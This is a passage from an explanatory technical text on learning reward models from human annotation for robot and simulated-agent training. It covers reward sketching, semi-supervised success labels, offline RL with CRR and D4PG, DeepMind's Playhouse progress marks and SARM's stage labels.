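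The same reviewer asked how many policies the team had trained. If the team chose the best of ten candidates for the full method but trained only one for each ablation, part of the difference would come from that selection. Selection could explain the gap between 28 and 35 successes, but hardly the gap between 1 and 35.

All the ablations used the same reward models. Even the policy that learned only from stacking episodes got its rewards from a model trained on sketches of other episodes too. The ablations therefore support using varied stored data once a good reward model exists, but they provide no evidence that sketching is better than other kinds of feedback. Testing this would require annotators to spend equal time on sketches, success labels and comparisons of clips. A reward model trained on each kind of annotation would then relabel the same stored data, and the same algorithm would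 learn a policy from each relabelled set.

### Inserting a USB key

In a separate experiment, Cabi and colleagues used sketching without the store or offline RL. They trained the policy and the reward model at the same time while the robot practised inserting a USB key into a computer port. They first collected and sketched 100 demonstrations. As the robot's behaviour changed, a person sketched further episodes to refine the reward model.

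Each episode lasted up to 15 seconds, or 150 steps, and both networks received images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The gripper started somewhere within a 6-centimetre cube, with a rotation of up to 8.6 degrees in each direction. If it reached the boundary of its workspace, the episode ended with a discount of zero, so no later reward counted. Because the reward model's predictions are always above zero, this discourages the policy from reaching the boundary. A separate safety controller limited the force on the key and the port.

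The team ran the experiment three times. The average success rate passed 80% within 8 hours, during which the annotator added 65 ± 10 sketches. Each run therefore needed about 165 sketches in total, far fewer than either block task, though it involved only one kind of object and a small workspace. The repeated runs also provide evidence about whether training again would produce an equally good policy. The block tests don't, because they measured only how well one policy worked from ten positions.

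The policy trained with the computer in one place, but it could still insert the key after someone moved the computer. The camera's view and the directions of movement are both relative to the wrist, so the port looks much the same in the camera image wherever the computer stands.

The experiment shows that a person can teach this task through sketches in a working day, but it doesn't compare sketching with a simpler reward. A computer can detect when a USB key is plugged in, so it would have been easy to reward success alone. Nie and colleagues later made this kind of comparison on other insertion tasks and found that adding a reward for progress helped considerably.

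### Later use of the data

Cabi and colleagues announced that they would release their datasets and some standard agents. A peer reviewer doubted that the data would help outside researchers, because they would need the same robot setup to test a policy. At least one later paper, *Latent Particle World Models* (2026), avoids that problem by using the project's recordings, under the name Sketchy, as one of its datasets for models that predict how a scene in a video will develop.

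*ALIGN* (2026) notes that robot policies increasingly build on *vision-language-action models*, which take images and written instructions as input and output the robot's movements. *RL Token* (2026) describes such models as learning from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. Learned estimates of progress and reward are still used, including to select or weight the episodes that these policies imitate.

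## Learning a reward from fewer annotated episodes

For each task that Cabi and colleagues trained from stored data, people sketched rewards for between 585 and 1,201 episodes. In December 2020, Konyushkova and colleagues, who had all worked on reward sketching, studied how far they could reduce that number. Their methods are *semi-supervised*: the reward model learns from a few annotated episodes and thousands of unannotated ones.

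They compared two kinds of annotation. A *success label* applies to a whole episode and means that the robot completed the task at some point. *Step labels* mark each time step 1 if the task is complete at that moment and 0 if it isn't. In the imagined episode with the dropped block, the step labels are 0 until 19 seconds and 1 afterwards. Neither kind records the first grip or the drop, so the reward model learns to recognise the finished task rather than progress towards it.

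These experiments used a simulated robot arm. The labels came from the simulator's own reward, which is 1 whenever the task is complete, and not from human annotators. The results therefore show how much the number of annotations matters, but not what happens when annotators make mistakes.

### The simulated tasks

The arm works in a basket 20 centimetres square, and two cameras provide images of 64 by 64 pixels. The four tasks are putting an object into a box, insertion, sliding and stacking with a banana. Each task has its own dataset of about 8,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

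The episodes are a learning agent's attempts, saved over three training runs per task, following a procedure that Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used in *Critic Regularized Regression*. Konyushkova and colleagues call the successful attempts demonstrations, although no person controlled the arm. Every episode in a store is an attempt at the same task, so the experiments don't test whether the methods can use recordings of other tasks, as reward sketching did.

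The reward models could learn from half of each store, and the policies from all of it. The table shows how many episodes had labels. Its last column gives the number of episodes in a separate set with step labels, which Konyushkova and colleagues used only to choose between reward models.

| Task | Success labels | Step labels | Step labels for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
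| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

A random one in 16 of the successful episodes has a success label. By that ratio, between a third and three quarters of the episodes in each store are successful.

The policies learn by *critic-regularised regression* (CRR), which Wang and colleagues introduced. Like D4PG, CRR trains a critic, but its policy imitates stored actions, as in behavioural cloning. It copies only the actions that the critic rates above the one the policy would have chosen. CRR can therefore leave out the drop at 11 seconds, which behavioural cloning would copy.

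### Treating unannotated episodes as failures

With only success labels, the simplest approach is to give a 1 to every step of the episodes annotated as successful and a 0 to every step of all other episodes. These *flat labels* are wrong because annotated successes get a 1 even while the gripper is still approaching the object, and unannotated successes get a 0 throughout.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained a reward model on flat labels and called the method ORIL. The model's prediction $R(s)$ for a frame $s$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\bar r$ is the frame's label, the loss is the *cross-entropy*:

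$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\bar r \log R(s) - (1 - \bar r)\log\big(1 - R(s)\big)$$

For a frame labeled 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training averages this loss separately over the successful episodes and the unannotated ones, then adds the two averages, so the small successful group counts as much as the large unannotated one.

A model can learn something useful from these labels as long as it doesn't memorise which episode each frame comes from. Suppose frames of the finished task make up 10% of the successful episodes and 4% of the unannotated ones. The best single prediction for these frames is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 0.71. Frames of the gripper approaching the object are about equally common in both groups, so their best prediction is 0.5. Frames of the finished task therefore get a higher reward, even though many of their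 labels are wrong.

If the model does memorise, its predictions simply repeat the flat labels. Żołna and colleagues guarded against this by randomly altering the training images and by keeping half of the unannotated episodes out of the reward model's training. They also tried two corrections for the wrong labels:

- *Positive-unlabelled learning* estimates what the loss would be on failures alone. It takes the loss from labelling all unannotated frames 0 and subtracts the part that hidden successes probably cause, which it estimates from the known successes. If the unannotated frames have an average loss of 0.6, the known successes would have 1.0 with the label 0, and half of the unannotated data is successful, the failures account for $0.6 - 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.1$. Żołna and colleagues assumed a share of one half for every task.
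- *TRAIL* uses the first ten frames of each episode, when the robot hasn't yet done anything meaningful. If the model gives higher rewards to these frames in successful episodes, it must be relying on something irrelevant, and training reverses the loss on them to discourage this.

The table gives the average returns for two of the tasks. The true reward is 1 for each step at which the task is complete, so the maximum return per episode is 400.

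| Training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Behavioural cloning, labelled successes only | 181 | 129 |
| CRR, flat labels as rewards | 58 | 208 |
| CRR, reward model without either correction | 173 | 232 |
| CRR, reward model with positive-unlabelled learning | 214 | 257 |
| CRR, reward model with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| CRR, true rewards | 312 | 300 |

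Using the flat labels directly as rewards worked much worse than training a model on them. On the sliding task, it also did worse than either form of cloning. TRAIL improved results on the sliding task but worsened them on the banana task. Positive-unlabelled learning improved results on both, and Żołna and colleagues made it their default. They describe the results as close to those with true rewards, which is fair for stacking but generous for sliding, where the policy earned only about 69% as much as one trained with true rewards.

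ORIL also handled poor data better than cloning did. On four other simulated tasks, Żołna and colleagues doubled the stored data by adding episodes from weak policies. Cloning got worse on all four, by as much as 37%, while ORIL improved slightly on two and got worse by 13% and 27% on the other two.

### Guessing when success begins

Konyushkova and colleagues tried to correct the labels within the successful episodes. A robot usually completes a task late in an episode, so their *time-guided* labels are 0 up to a chosen time $t_0$ and 1 after it. Unannotated episodes still get 0 throughout, and the loss is again cross-entropy.

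All episodes of a task share the same $t_0$, so the labels are only approximate. With $t_0$ at 15 seconds, the episode with the dropped block would be wrongly labeled 1 for four seconds, because the block is not in place until 19 seconds. An episode that finishes at 12 seconds would be wrongly labeled 0 for three seconds.

To refine these labels, Konyushkova and colleagues split the episodes into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They used each model to predict rewards for the other half, replaced the original labels with these predictions, and trained both models again. This procedure can be repeated several times.

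The exchange can correct both kinds of mistake. If B contains an unannotated success, its final frames are labelled 0, but they look like the finished tasks that the model trained on A has learned to reward, so that model gives them a higher label. It gives a lower label to the frames at 16 seconds, in which the gripper is still holding the block, because they resemble many frames labelled 0 in A. If each model relabelled its own training data, it could repeat the labels it had memorised.

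The refined models produced some of the best policies on all four tasks, and on several tasks these policies came close to those trained with true rewards. Behavioural cloning on the same successful episodes reached only one third to two thirds of the true-reward score. Successive rounds of refinement improved the weaker policies but changed the best ones little, so refinement mainly reduced the harm from a poor choice of $t_0$ or learning rate.

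### A few episodes with step labels

Step labels remove the need to guess when success begins in an episode. Konyushkova and colleagues first trained a reward model on only the 16 to 47 episodes that had step labels. The resulting policies were sometimes no better than behavioural cloning. The labelled episodes were all successful, so they provided little evidence about the failures that make up much of the stored data.

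They then added the unannotated episodes, labeling every step 0. Performance improved greatly and came close to the performance with true rewards on all four tasks. Some of the added labels are wrong, but the model can learn what a finished task looks like from the correct step labels, and the zeros give it thousands of examples of other states.

Another experiment increased the number of episodes with step labels up to eightfold, to between 128 and 376. Models trained only on these episodes improved substantially but seldom matched those that also used zeros. The combined method worked about as well with the original number of annotations as with eight times as many. For these tasks, unannotated episodes were a good substitute for more annotation.

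Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step labels are unnecessary when 200 to 300 successful episodes are available, but can compensate for having only 20 to 50. These counts aren't directly comparable with the hundreds of sketches per real task, because the simulated labels were error-free and only had to identify the finished task.

### Choosing a reward model

Choosing a reward model also required annotations beyond those used for training. Konyushkova and colleagues trained many models with different settings and compared their predictions with step labels on the episodes in the last column of the first table. Including the training episodes, between 95 and 117 episodes per task had step labels. The methods that trained on success labels alone used the same extra episodes, so they depended on step labels too.

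*Accuracy*, the share of frames that a model classifies correctly, was no help in choosing a model. If the task is complete in only 20 of 400 frames, a model that predicts failure everywhere is 95% accurate. The loss on held-out episodes was misleading too, because many of their training-style labels were guesses. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore used three other scores:

- *Precision* is the share of the frames classified as successful that really are. If a model picks out 30 frames and 15 are correct, its precision is 50%.
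- The *F-score* combines precision with *recall*, the share of the truly successful frames that the model finds. Finding 15 of 20 gives a recall of 75%, and the F-score is $2 \times 0.50 \times 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60$.
- The *area under the precision-recall curve* summarises how precision changes with recall as the threshold for calling a frame successful moves. A perfect model has an area of 1.

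All three scores correlated with the return of the policies, but too loosely to identify the best reward model in advance. Very high scores reliably went with good policies, but some low-scoring ORIL models also produced useful policies on the insertion task. The published learning curves show the best policy among those trained with the top model on each score. Someone with a real robot would have to run these policies to find out which was best.

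Reward models for language models show a similar pattern. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model's score on the benchmark is a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several finished answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the result also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model.

### How much the policy learner matters

Konyushkova and colleagues describe offline RL as forgiving of errors in the reward, because imperfect reward models could still produce good policies. In their supplementary experiment, however, this tolerance depended on the algorithm. They trained policies with CRR and with D4PG, the algorithm from the reward-sketching work, using either true rewards or the predictions of one reward model. With true rewards, D4PG did reasonably well on two tasks and scored above zero on the other two. With the learned reward,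 CRR stayed near its true-reward performance, while D4PG failed completely on all four tasks.

Konyushkova and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that CRR uses the rewards only to train the critic, while its policy learns by something close to behavioural cloning. D4PG also uses rewards only to train its critic, so the two algorithms differ in how the policy learns from the critic. Suppose the stored actions for some situation move the gripper about 2 centimetres, and the critic correctly estimates their return at 20. For a movement of 10 centimetres, which the robot has never tried, the critic wrongly estimates 35. D4PG changes the policy in whatever direction raises the estimate, so the policy can end up choosing the 10-centimetre movement. CRR can only imitate stored actions, so the error has much less influence on it.

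Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) provide indirect support in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 256 policies for each of their simulated tasks, using behavioural cloning, CRR and D4PG with the same rule for updating the critic. The critics overestimated the returns of D4PG's policies the most and those of the cloned policies the least. On some tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated returns and the worst actual performance. These experiments used true rewards, so D4PG had these problems even without the errors that a learned reward model would add.

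Żołna and colleagues also saw returns close to zero when they combined D4PG with a learned reward. This is weak independent confirmation because the two groups shared members and used nearly the same methods.

Yet D4PG did learn from predicted rewards in Cabi and colleagues' experiments on real robots. Their reward model gave credit for partial progress, their stored data covered many tasks, and annotators sketched rewards for the policies' mistakes between rounds of training. Any of these could explain the difference, but neither team tested them separately. The simulated experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that CRR tolerated the errors of these particular reward models.

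A good policy is also weak evidence that the reward model used to train it is good. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies with rewards that were zero everywhere, random or the negative of the true reward (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The policies still performed well on many benchmark datasets. Li and colleagues attribute this to algorithms that avoid unfamiliar actions, combined with datasets in which staying close to familiar behaviour is a good strategy. They recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control.

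Konyushkova and colleagues report no such control, but the results of Żołna and colleagues suggest roughly how it might turn out. If the rewards were useless, CRR would have no sound basis for choosing between stored actions and would probably behave much like cloning on all the stored data. Sliding is a better test of a reward model than stacking the banana, because cloning earned only 103 points for sliding, compared with 312 with true rewards, but 210 for stacking, compared with 300.

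### Leaving the zeros in place

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether unannotated episodes need a learned reward. They kept the true reward for each annotated step and gave every unannotated step a reward of zero, even where the task was finished. Konyushkova and colleagues use zeros only as labels for training a reward model, which can still predict a high reward for a finished task in an unannotated episode.

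On four simulated tasks with doors and drawers, this simple rule gave an average success rate of 56%. A reward model trained on the annotated data reached 41%, and discarding the unannotated episodes gave 33%. Yu and colleagues raised their result to 71% by favouring the unannotated steps that a cautious critic rated highly. Results varied widely between tasks, however. For closing a door, the reward model succeeded in 99% of attempts and the simple rule in only 12%.

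They explain that a zero can underestimate a reward but never overestimate it, provided that zero is the lowest possible reward. A reward model makes errors in both directions, and training steers the policy toward the overestimates. The rule worked less well when the annotated episodes were mediocre and the rest were random. In one such test with a simulated hopping robot, the policy scored 9.9 with the rule and 28.7 when it learned from the annotated data alone.

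These results challenge reward models that learn only from annotated episodes more than they challenge semi-supervised ones. Yu and colleagues did test two methods that treated unannotated data as negative examples, and both averaged below the ordinary reward model on the door and drawer tasks. But neither method used the exchange of labels that helped Konyushkova and colleagues.

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also combines a small amount of data with rewards and a much larger amount without. It estimates a lower bound on the reward, which is a compromise between using predicted rewards and setting missing rewards to zero. A step with an uncertain reward then gets a cautious value, while a step that clearly shows success can still get a high one.

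## Marking moments of progress and regress in a virtual house

Each reward model described so far learned a task that researchers had chosen in advance, such as stacking a block or plugging in a USB key. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team needed a model that could judge whatever people asked an agent to do. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in November 2022, the team had people give instructions to an agent in a simulated house. Annotators later watched the recordings and clicked on moments when the agent visibly advanced towards its goal or moved away from it.

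These clicks, or *progress marks*, are simpler than reward sketches, but the team collected them on a much larger scale. Annotators placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recordings. Cabi and colleagues' entire store held a little over 400 hours.

### The Playhouse

The team calls its simulated house the Playhouse. Its rooms, furniture and objects change from one episode to the next. Two players move through it as virtual robots and can type messages to each other. One player, the *setter*, gives instructions and asks questions. The other, the *solver*, carries out the instructions and answers the questions. Setters either invent tasks freely or build them from a prompt, such as asking for three objects in a row. People asked for a tower of tissue rolls, a count of the bananas in the pantry and "2 water swimming objects".

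*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the first stage of training, in which the agent learned the solver's role by behavioural cloning from nearly three years' worth of recorded play between people. An untrained agent moves at random, so annotators would find almost no progress to mark. The cloned agent succeeded in over 70% of its interactions with people, which was 75% of the human success rate.

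Cloning gives every step equal weight in training. As *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out, doing nothing for one step counts as much as grasping an object, although the grasp may decide whether the task succeeds. In the 2021 recordings, players were idle for 69% of the time on average. A reward can direct learning to the few steps that matter.

The team therefore recorded the cloned agent with human setters and had annotators mark some of these episodes. Annotators also marked episodes between two people, which mostly show long stretches of good behaviour. In a third kind of episode, a second person watched the agent, took over when it failed and handed back control after completing the task, so these recordings show both a mistake and its correction. Operators in the reward-sketching work had taken over from policies in the same way.

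### What annotators mark

The annotation interface shows the episode from the solver's viewpoint, together with the dialogue. As in reward sketching, annotators move the cursor to go back and forth through the video. They place a positive mark when the solver completes an instruction or gets closer to completing one, and a negative mark when it makes a clear mistake or does something irrelevant.

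The team's guidance for annotators uses the example of putting an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. Annotators give one positive mark for picking up the duck, another for entering the bedroom and a third for placing the duck on the shelf. They give a negative mark for picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking objects over. They also mark everything the solver writes. For example, if the setter mentions a ball, asking whether the setter means the white one or the red one counts as progress.

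On average, each episode received 14 marks, or one every 21 seconds, from 1.2 annotators. A mark has no height, so annotators can't disagree about the scale as they did with sketches. But they also can't show that one step matters more than another, so entering the right room counts as much as finishing the task. Annotators also use negative marks both for actions that undo earlier progress, such as dropping the duck, and for ones that don't, such as making an irrelevant remark.

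### Turning marks into comparisons

The team treated each mark as a comparison between earlier and later moments of the same episode, because free-form Playhouse episodes differ too much to rank against each other. With language models, researchers can instead compare two answers to the same prompt.

The result is the *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model*, named after the standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, which Christiano and colleagues also used. A network estimates a *utility* $U(t)$ from all the images and dialogue up to time $t$. For two moments $t_1$ and $t_2$, of which $t_2$ is later, the probability that an annotator prefers the later one is

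$$P(t_2 \text{ preferred to } t_1) = \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid function as in the reward-sketching network. The loss for the pair depends on the marks between the two moments:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big) & \text{if all are positive} \\ -\ln \sigma\big(U(t_1) - U(t_2)\big) & \text{if all are negative} \\ C\,\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)^2 & \text{if there are none} \end{cases}$$

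Training ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The constant $C$ sets how much unmarked pairs count.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses these signs. The main equation in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* omits the minus sign and subtracts the preferred moment's utility from the other moment's. Minimising that expression would still favour the right order, but the gradients would be largest for pairs already in the right order, and the expression would have no lower limit.

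### A worked example

Suppose an annotator places positive marks at 40 and 70 seconds and a negative mark at 95 seconds. The table shows what training does with four pairs of moments.

| Pair | Marks in between | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s and 80 s | Positive at 40 s and 70 s | Raises the utility at 80 s above that at 30 s |
| 80 s and 100 s | Negative at 95 s | Raises the utility at 80 s above that at 100 s |
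| 60 s and 100 s | Positive at 70 s, negative at 95 s | None, because the marks conflict |
| 45 s and 65 s | None | Brings the two utilities closer together |

If the half-trained network estimates utilities of 0.2 at 30 seconds, 1.2 at 80 and 1.0 at 100, it gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers 80 seconds to 30, for a loss of 0.31. It gives only a 55% chance that the annotator prefers 80 seconds to 100, for a loss of 0.60, so training adjusts the estimates for this pair more.

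A few clicks therefore produce many comparisons. The two positive marks alone rank every moment in the first 40 seconds below every moment between 70 and 95 seconds. Small timing errors also affect few of the comparisons. If the annotator clicks at 42 seconds for something that happened at 40, only pairs that include a moment from the two seconds in between are mislabeled.

The annotator prefers 80 seconds to both 60 and 100, but the marks don't show whether the mistake at 95 seconds undid more than the solver had gained at 70, so 60 and 100 can't be ranked against each other. In a reward sketch, the height of the curve would show which change was larger. Long stretches of an episode often contain marks of both progress and regress, so the model learns less about how moments far apart compare.

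Utilities also have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to all of them would change neither the probabilities nor the losses, and this method has no equivalent of the success loss that pushed every finished stack above 0.9. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that scores learned through the Bradley–Terry formula are meaningful only as an ordering of items like those compared in training. Here, training compares moments from the same episode, so a moment with a utility of 1.2 in one episode is not necessarily better than one with a utility of 0.8 in another.

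### Teaching the model to check the instruction

Cabi and colleagues' reward network could judge progress with a block from a single frame, but whether picking up a duck is good or bad depends on the setter's request. The Playhouse reward model therefore has the same design as the agent, including a memory for earlier images and messages. It starts with the cloned agent's weights. While it learns from the marks, it also continues to train on imitating people and on recognising whether an image and a piece of text belong together.

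The team also created artificial mistakes during training. With a probability of 0.33 for each episode, they made a negative example by replacing either the setter's instruction or something the solver wrote with its equivalent from another episode. If the solver puts a duck on a shelf but the new instruction asks it to count the candles, its previously correct behaviour becomes a mistake. Without such examples, a model could learn that picking things up is usually good, whatever the setter wanted.

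In one episode kept out of training, the setter asked for a row of yellow fruit. The predicted reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another, the team replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones, and the predicted reward became negative. It fell less for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones.

### Predicting the marks directly

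As an alternative, the team trained a model to predict the marks themselves. At each step, this model estimates the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, taking its previous output into account. During reinforcement learning, the system samples one of the three outcomes from these probabilities and gives the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0. Agents trained this way did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than those trained with the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model.

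The team doesn't explain this, but timing may be the reason. The agent receives 3.75 images a second, or 1,125 in five minutes, so 14 marks fall on only about 1% of the steps. A model that predicts marks has to identify the exact step at which someone clicked, while most comparisons between moments stay the same if the click is slightly early or late. Drawing the reward at random also adds noise.

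### Training against replayed instructions

The utility model supplies a reward for each step through the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(t+1) - U(t)$$

Over any stretch of an episode, these rewards add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. In the worked example, the solver receives a total of 1.0 between 30 and 80 seconds and loses 0.2 between 80 and 100. Once the task is complete, the solver receives nothing for standing still as long as the utility stays constant. In the reward-sketching work, however, the policy received the predicted reward itself at every step, so it kept receiving reward after it had finished the stack.

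The discount was 0.96 per step, so a reward 50 steps away counts for only 13% of its value. If each step corresponds to one image, 50 steps take about 13 seconds. The agent therefore relies heavily on rewards for intermediate progress, and the team warned that poor-quality progress marks could make the agent short-sighted.

The agent learned by acting in the simulator, whereas the robot policies learned only from stored episodes. People couldn't give it live instructions for all this practice, so the team used *setter-replay*. The simulator restores the layout of a recorded episode and repeats everything the human setter did and wrote, while the agent acts freely. This gives the agent new experience with real human requests, but the setter can no longer react, for example by answering if the agent asks which ball to fetch.

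The team tried to overcome this by training a second agent to imitate human setters. Solvers that practised with this agent did as well in live evaluation as those that used replay. They also did as well on an easier test, but worse on one with difficult instructions.

Each training batch was half replayed episodes and half recordings of two people, which the agent continued to imitate. Imitation probably helped keep the agent's behaviour close to what the reward model could score accurately, since the team acknowledged that the model's scores are useful only near the current policy.

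### Results of the 2022 experiments

The clearest improvement was on a scripted task in which the agent has to put one object next to another. The cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The new agent also did better on the five other scripted tasks, and it outperformed a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

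Another test used 162 scenarios from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent. For each one, the simulator replayed a recorded episode up to a set point, then the agent took over and annotators judged whether it succeeded. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times. Reinforcement learning made the agent succeed more often and finish faster.

In live evaluation, people gave the agent instructions for five minutes and then judged whether each interaction had succeeded. The agent succeeded 89% of the time. This is 93% of the human solvers' rate according to the paper's text and 92% according to a figure caption, so human solvers must have succeeded about 96% of the time.

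These percentages depend on the instructions people chose to give, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people give somewhat easier ones to less competent agents. This would help the cloned agent most, so reinforcement learning may have improved performance more than the live results suggest. It could also make the agent trained with reinforcement learning look closer to human solvers than it was.

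Reinforcement learning improved the agent's movements more than its answers to questions. This may be partly because the training gave reinforcement learning only a fifth as much weight for language as for movement. The team tested two ways of learning from the progress marks, but it didn't train agents on sketches or success labels of the same episodes, so the experiments don't show how the marks compare with other kinds of human annotation.

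### Two rounds of tower building

The team also tested whether it could repeat the process. It asked people to have the cloned agent build towers, and let them choose details such as the objects and location. This produced 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked them, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent. People then recorded another 66,000 episodes with the new agent. The team added these to the training data, updated the reward model and trained another agent.

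The success rates appear in a chart in DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), a post that accompanied the paper:

| Solver | Annotated tower episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | None | 28% |
| Agent after round 1 | 55,000 | 57% |
| Agent after round 2 | 121,000 | 72% |
| People | – | 61% |

The improvement in the second round could have come from more annotated episodes or from episodes that show the newer agent's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh clips mattered, but the Interactive Agents Team didn't test the two explanations separately. Doing so would have required another 66,000 episodes from the original cloned agent.

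The agent did beat the average person in this test, but the average was low for reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of building towers. On an earlier set of Playhouse scenarios, average human players scored about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* examines 100 human episodes from that set that annotators had labelled as failures:

| Reason for the failure label | Episodes |
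|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was imprecise | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
| The annotator was too strict | 15 |
| The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

If the same proportions applied to towers, players who made no attempt would account for about 10 of the 39 percentage points by which people fell short, almost as much as the agent's 11-point lead. The agent was more reliable than an ordinary participant, but the test doesn't show that it built towers better than a person who was trying to.

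The two rounds also used about 121,000 annotated episodes, roughly 100 times the 1,201 that people sketched for stacking blocks with a real robot. The comparison is rough, because the tower instructions varied much more than the stacking task did, and marking a moment takes less work than sketching a curve. Still, few robotics groups could collect that many episodes for one kind of task.

### Later work in the same house

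DeepMind's later work in the Playhouse used simpler judgements. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used episodes in which annotators had marked the moment, if any, when the agent succeeded. A majority vote settled disagreements about whether it had succeeded, and the median of the marks set the time. Du and colleagues then trained a model, already pretrained on images and text, to judge from a short clip whether the agent had completed the task. They hoped the pretraining would help it judge success on unfamiliar instructions.

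*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a newer DeepMind agent that trained partly in the Playhouse. Its main reinforcement learning stage used tasks whose completion a program could verify. To let the agent practise in unfamiliar games, the SIMA team had a Gemini model watch each episode and score it from 0 to 100. The team adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of episodes. Comparing whole episodes was practical here because both episodes in a pair were attempts at the same instruction.

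Whole episodes can also be compared without the Bradley–Terry formula, which has a model score each episode separately and connects the two scores only in the loss. *Robometer* (2026), which trains a general reward model for robots, instead gives the network both videos at once and trains it to predict which one better follows the instruction. On unfamiliar data, this raised the agreement between predicted and correct rankings from 0.325 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect. During robot training, there is usually only one video to judge, so the same network also learns to estimate progress and success from a single episode.

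## Labelling stages and directions of change

Household tasks often take longer than stacking a block, so each episode takes longer to annotate. A person steering a robot, for example, needs one to three minutes to fold a crumpled T-shirt. Two systems for folding cloth ask annotators for simpler labels than a reward curve. In SARM, people mark where one stage ends and the next begins. In ARM, they only decide whether a short segment advances the task, stalls it or sets it back. Both systems use the resulting progress estimates mainly to choose which parts of their demonstrations a policy should imitate.

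### From stage boundaries to numbers

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) start from a weakness of time labels, which define progress as the share of the episode that has elapsed. Flattening a T-shirt takes much longer in some attempts than in others, so a flattened shirt can be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Their annotators instead split each episode into a fixed list of stages by recording the first and last frame of each one. If stage $k$ lasts $L_{i,k}$ frames in episode $i$, which has $T_i$ frames in total, the stage's average share over all $M$ annotated episodes is

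$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{L_{1,k}}{T_1} + \frac{L_{2,k}}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{L_{M,k}}{T_M}\right)$$

These shares fix the progress value at every boundary:

| Stage | Average share | Progress at start | Progress at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the T-shirt from the pile | 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.35 | 0.90 |
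| Put it in the corner | 10% | 0.90 | 1 |

Between boundaries, progress rises in a straight line. If stage $k$ runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages, frame $t$ gets the value

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

Suppose flattening lasts from 10 to 30 seconds in one episode and from 10 to 90 seconds in another. Halfway through the stage, at 20 and 50 seconds, both episodes get $0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. Both get 0.35 once the shirt is flat.

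Annotators don't have to judge how much a stage is worth, because its value is the time it usually takes. Within a stage, though, the label still depends only on time, so it keeps rising even if the robot flattens half the shirt, crumples it and starts again. Annotators also marked serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, and Chen and colleagues avoided the worst cases by training the reward model only on episodes without any.

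### Estimating the stage, then the progress within it

The reward model consists of two networks with the same design. Each receives the robot's joint positions and nine images from a camera above the table: the first frame of the episode and eight later frames, one second apart. One network estimates the probability of each stage. The other takes the most likely stage as an additional input and estimates how much of it is complete, from 0 to 1. If the stage is folding and the second network's estimate is 0.4, total progress is $0.35 + 0.55 \times 0.4 = 0.57$. An error about the stage can therefore cause a large error in total progress. If the first network misclassified this frame as flattening, the total could not exceed 0.35.

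The training episodes contain no serious mistakes, so on their own they would give the model few examples of falling progress. To create more, Chen and colleagues borrowed a method from ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns from time labels. They appended up to four earlier frames, in reverse order, to the end of a training sequence, so that a folded shirt appears to unfold.

SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 attempts by a real robot, which were split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. A version trained without reversed frames sorted 30 correctly, and ReWiND sorted 27. On a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM's lead over ReWiND was smaller, at 30 to 28. This fits the idea that stage labels help most when stages vary a lot in length, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

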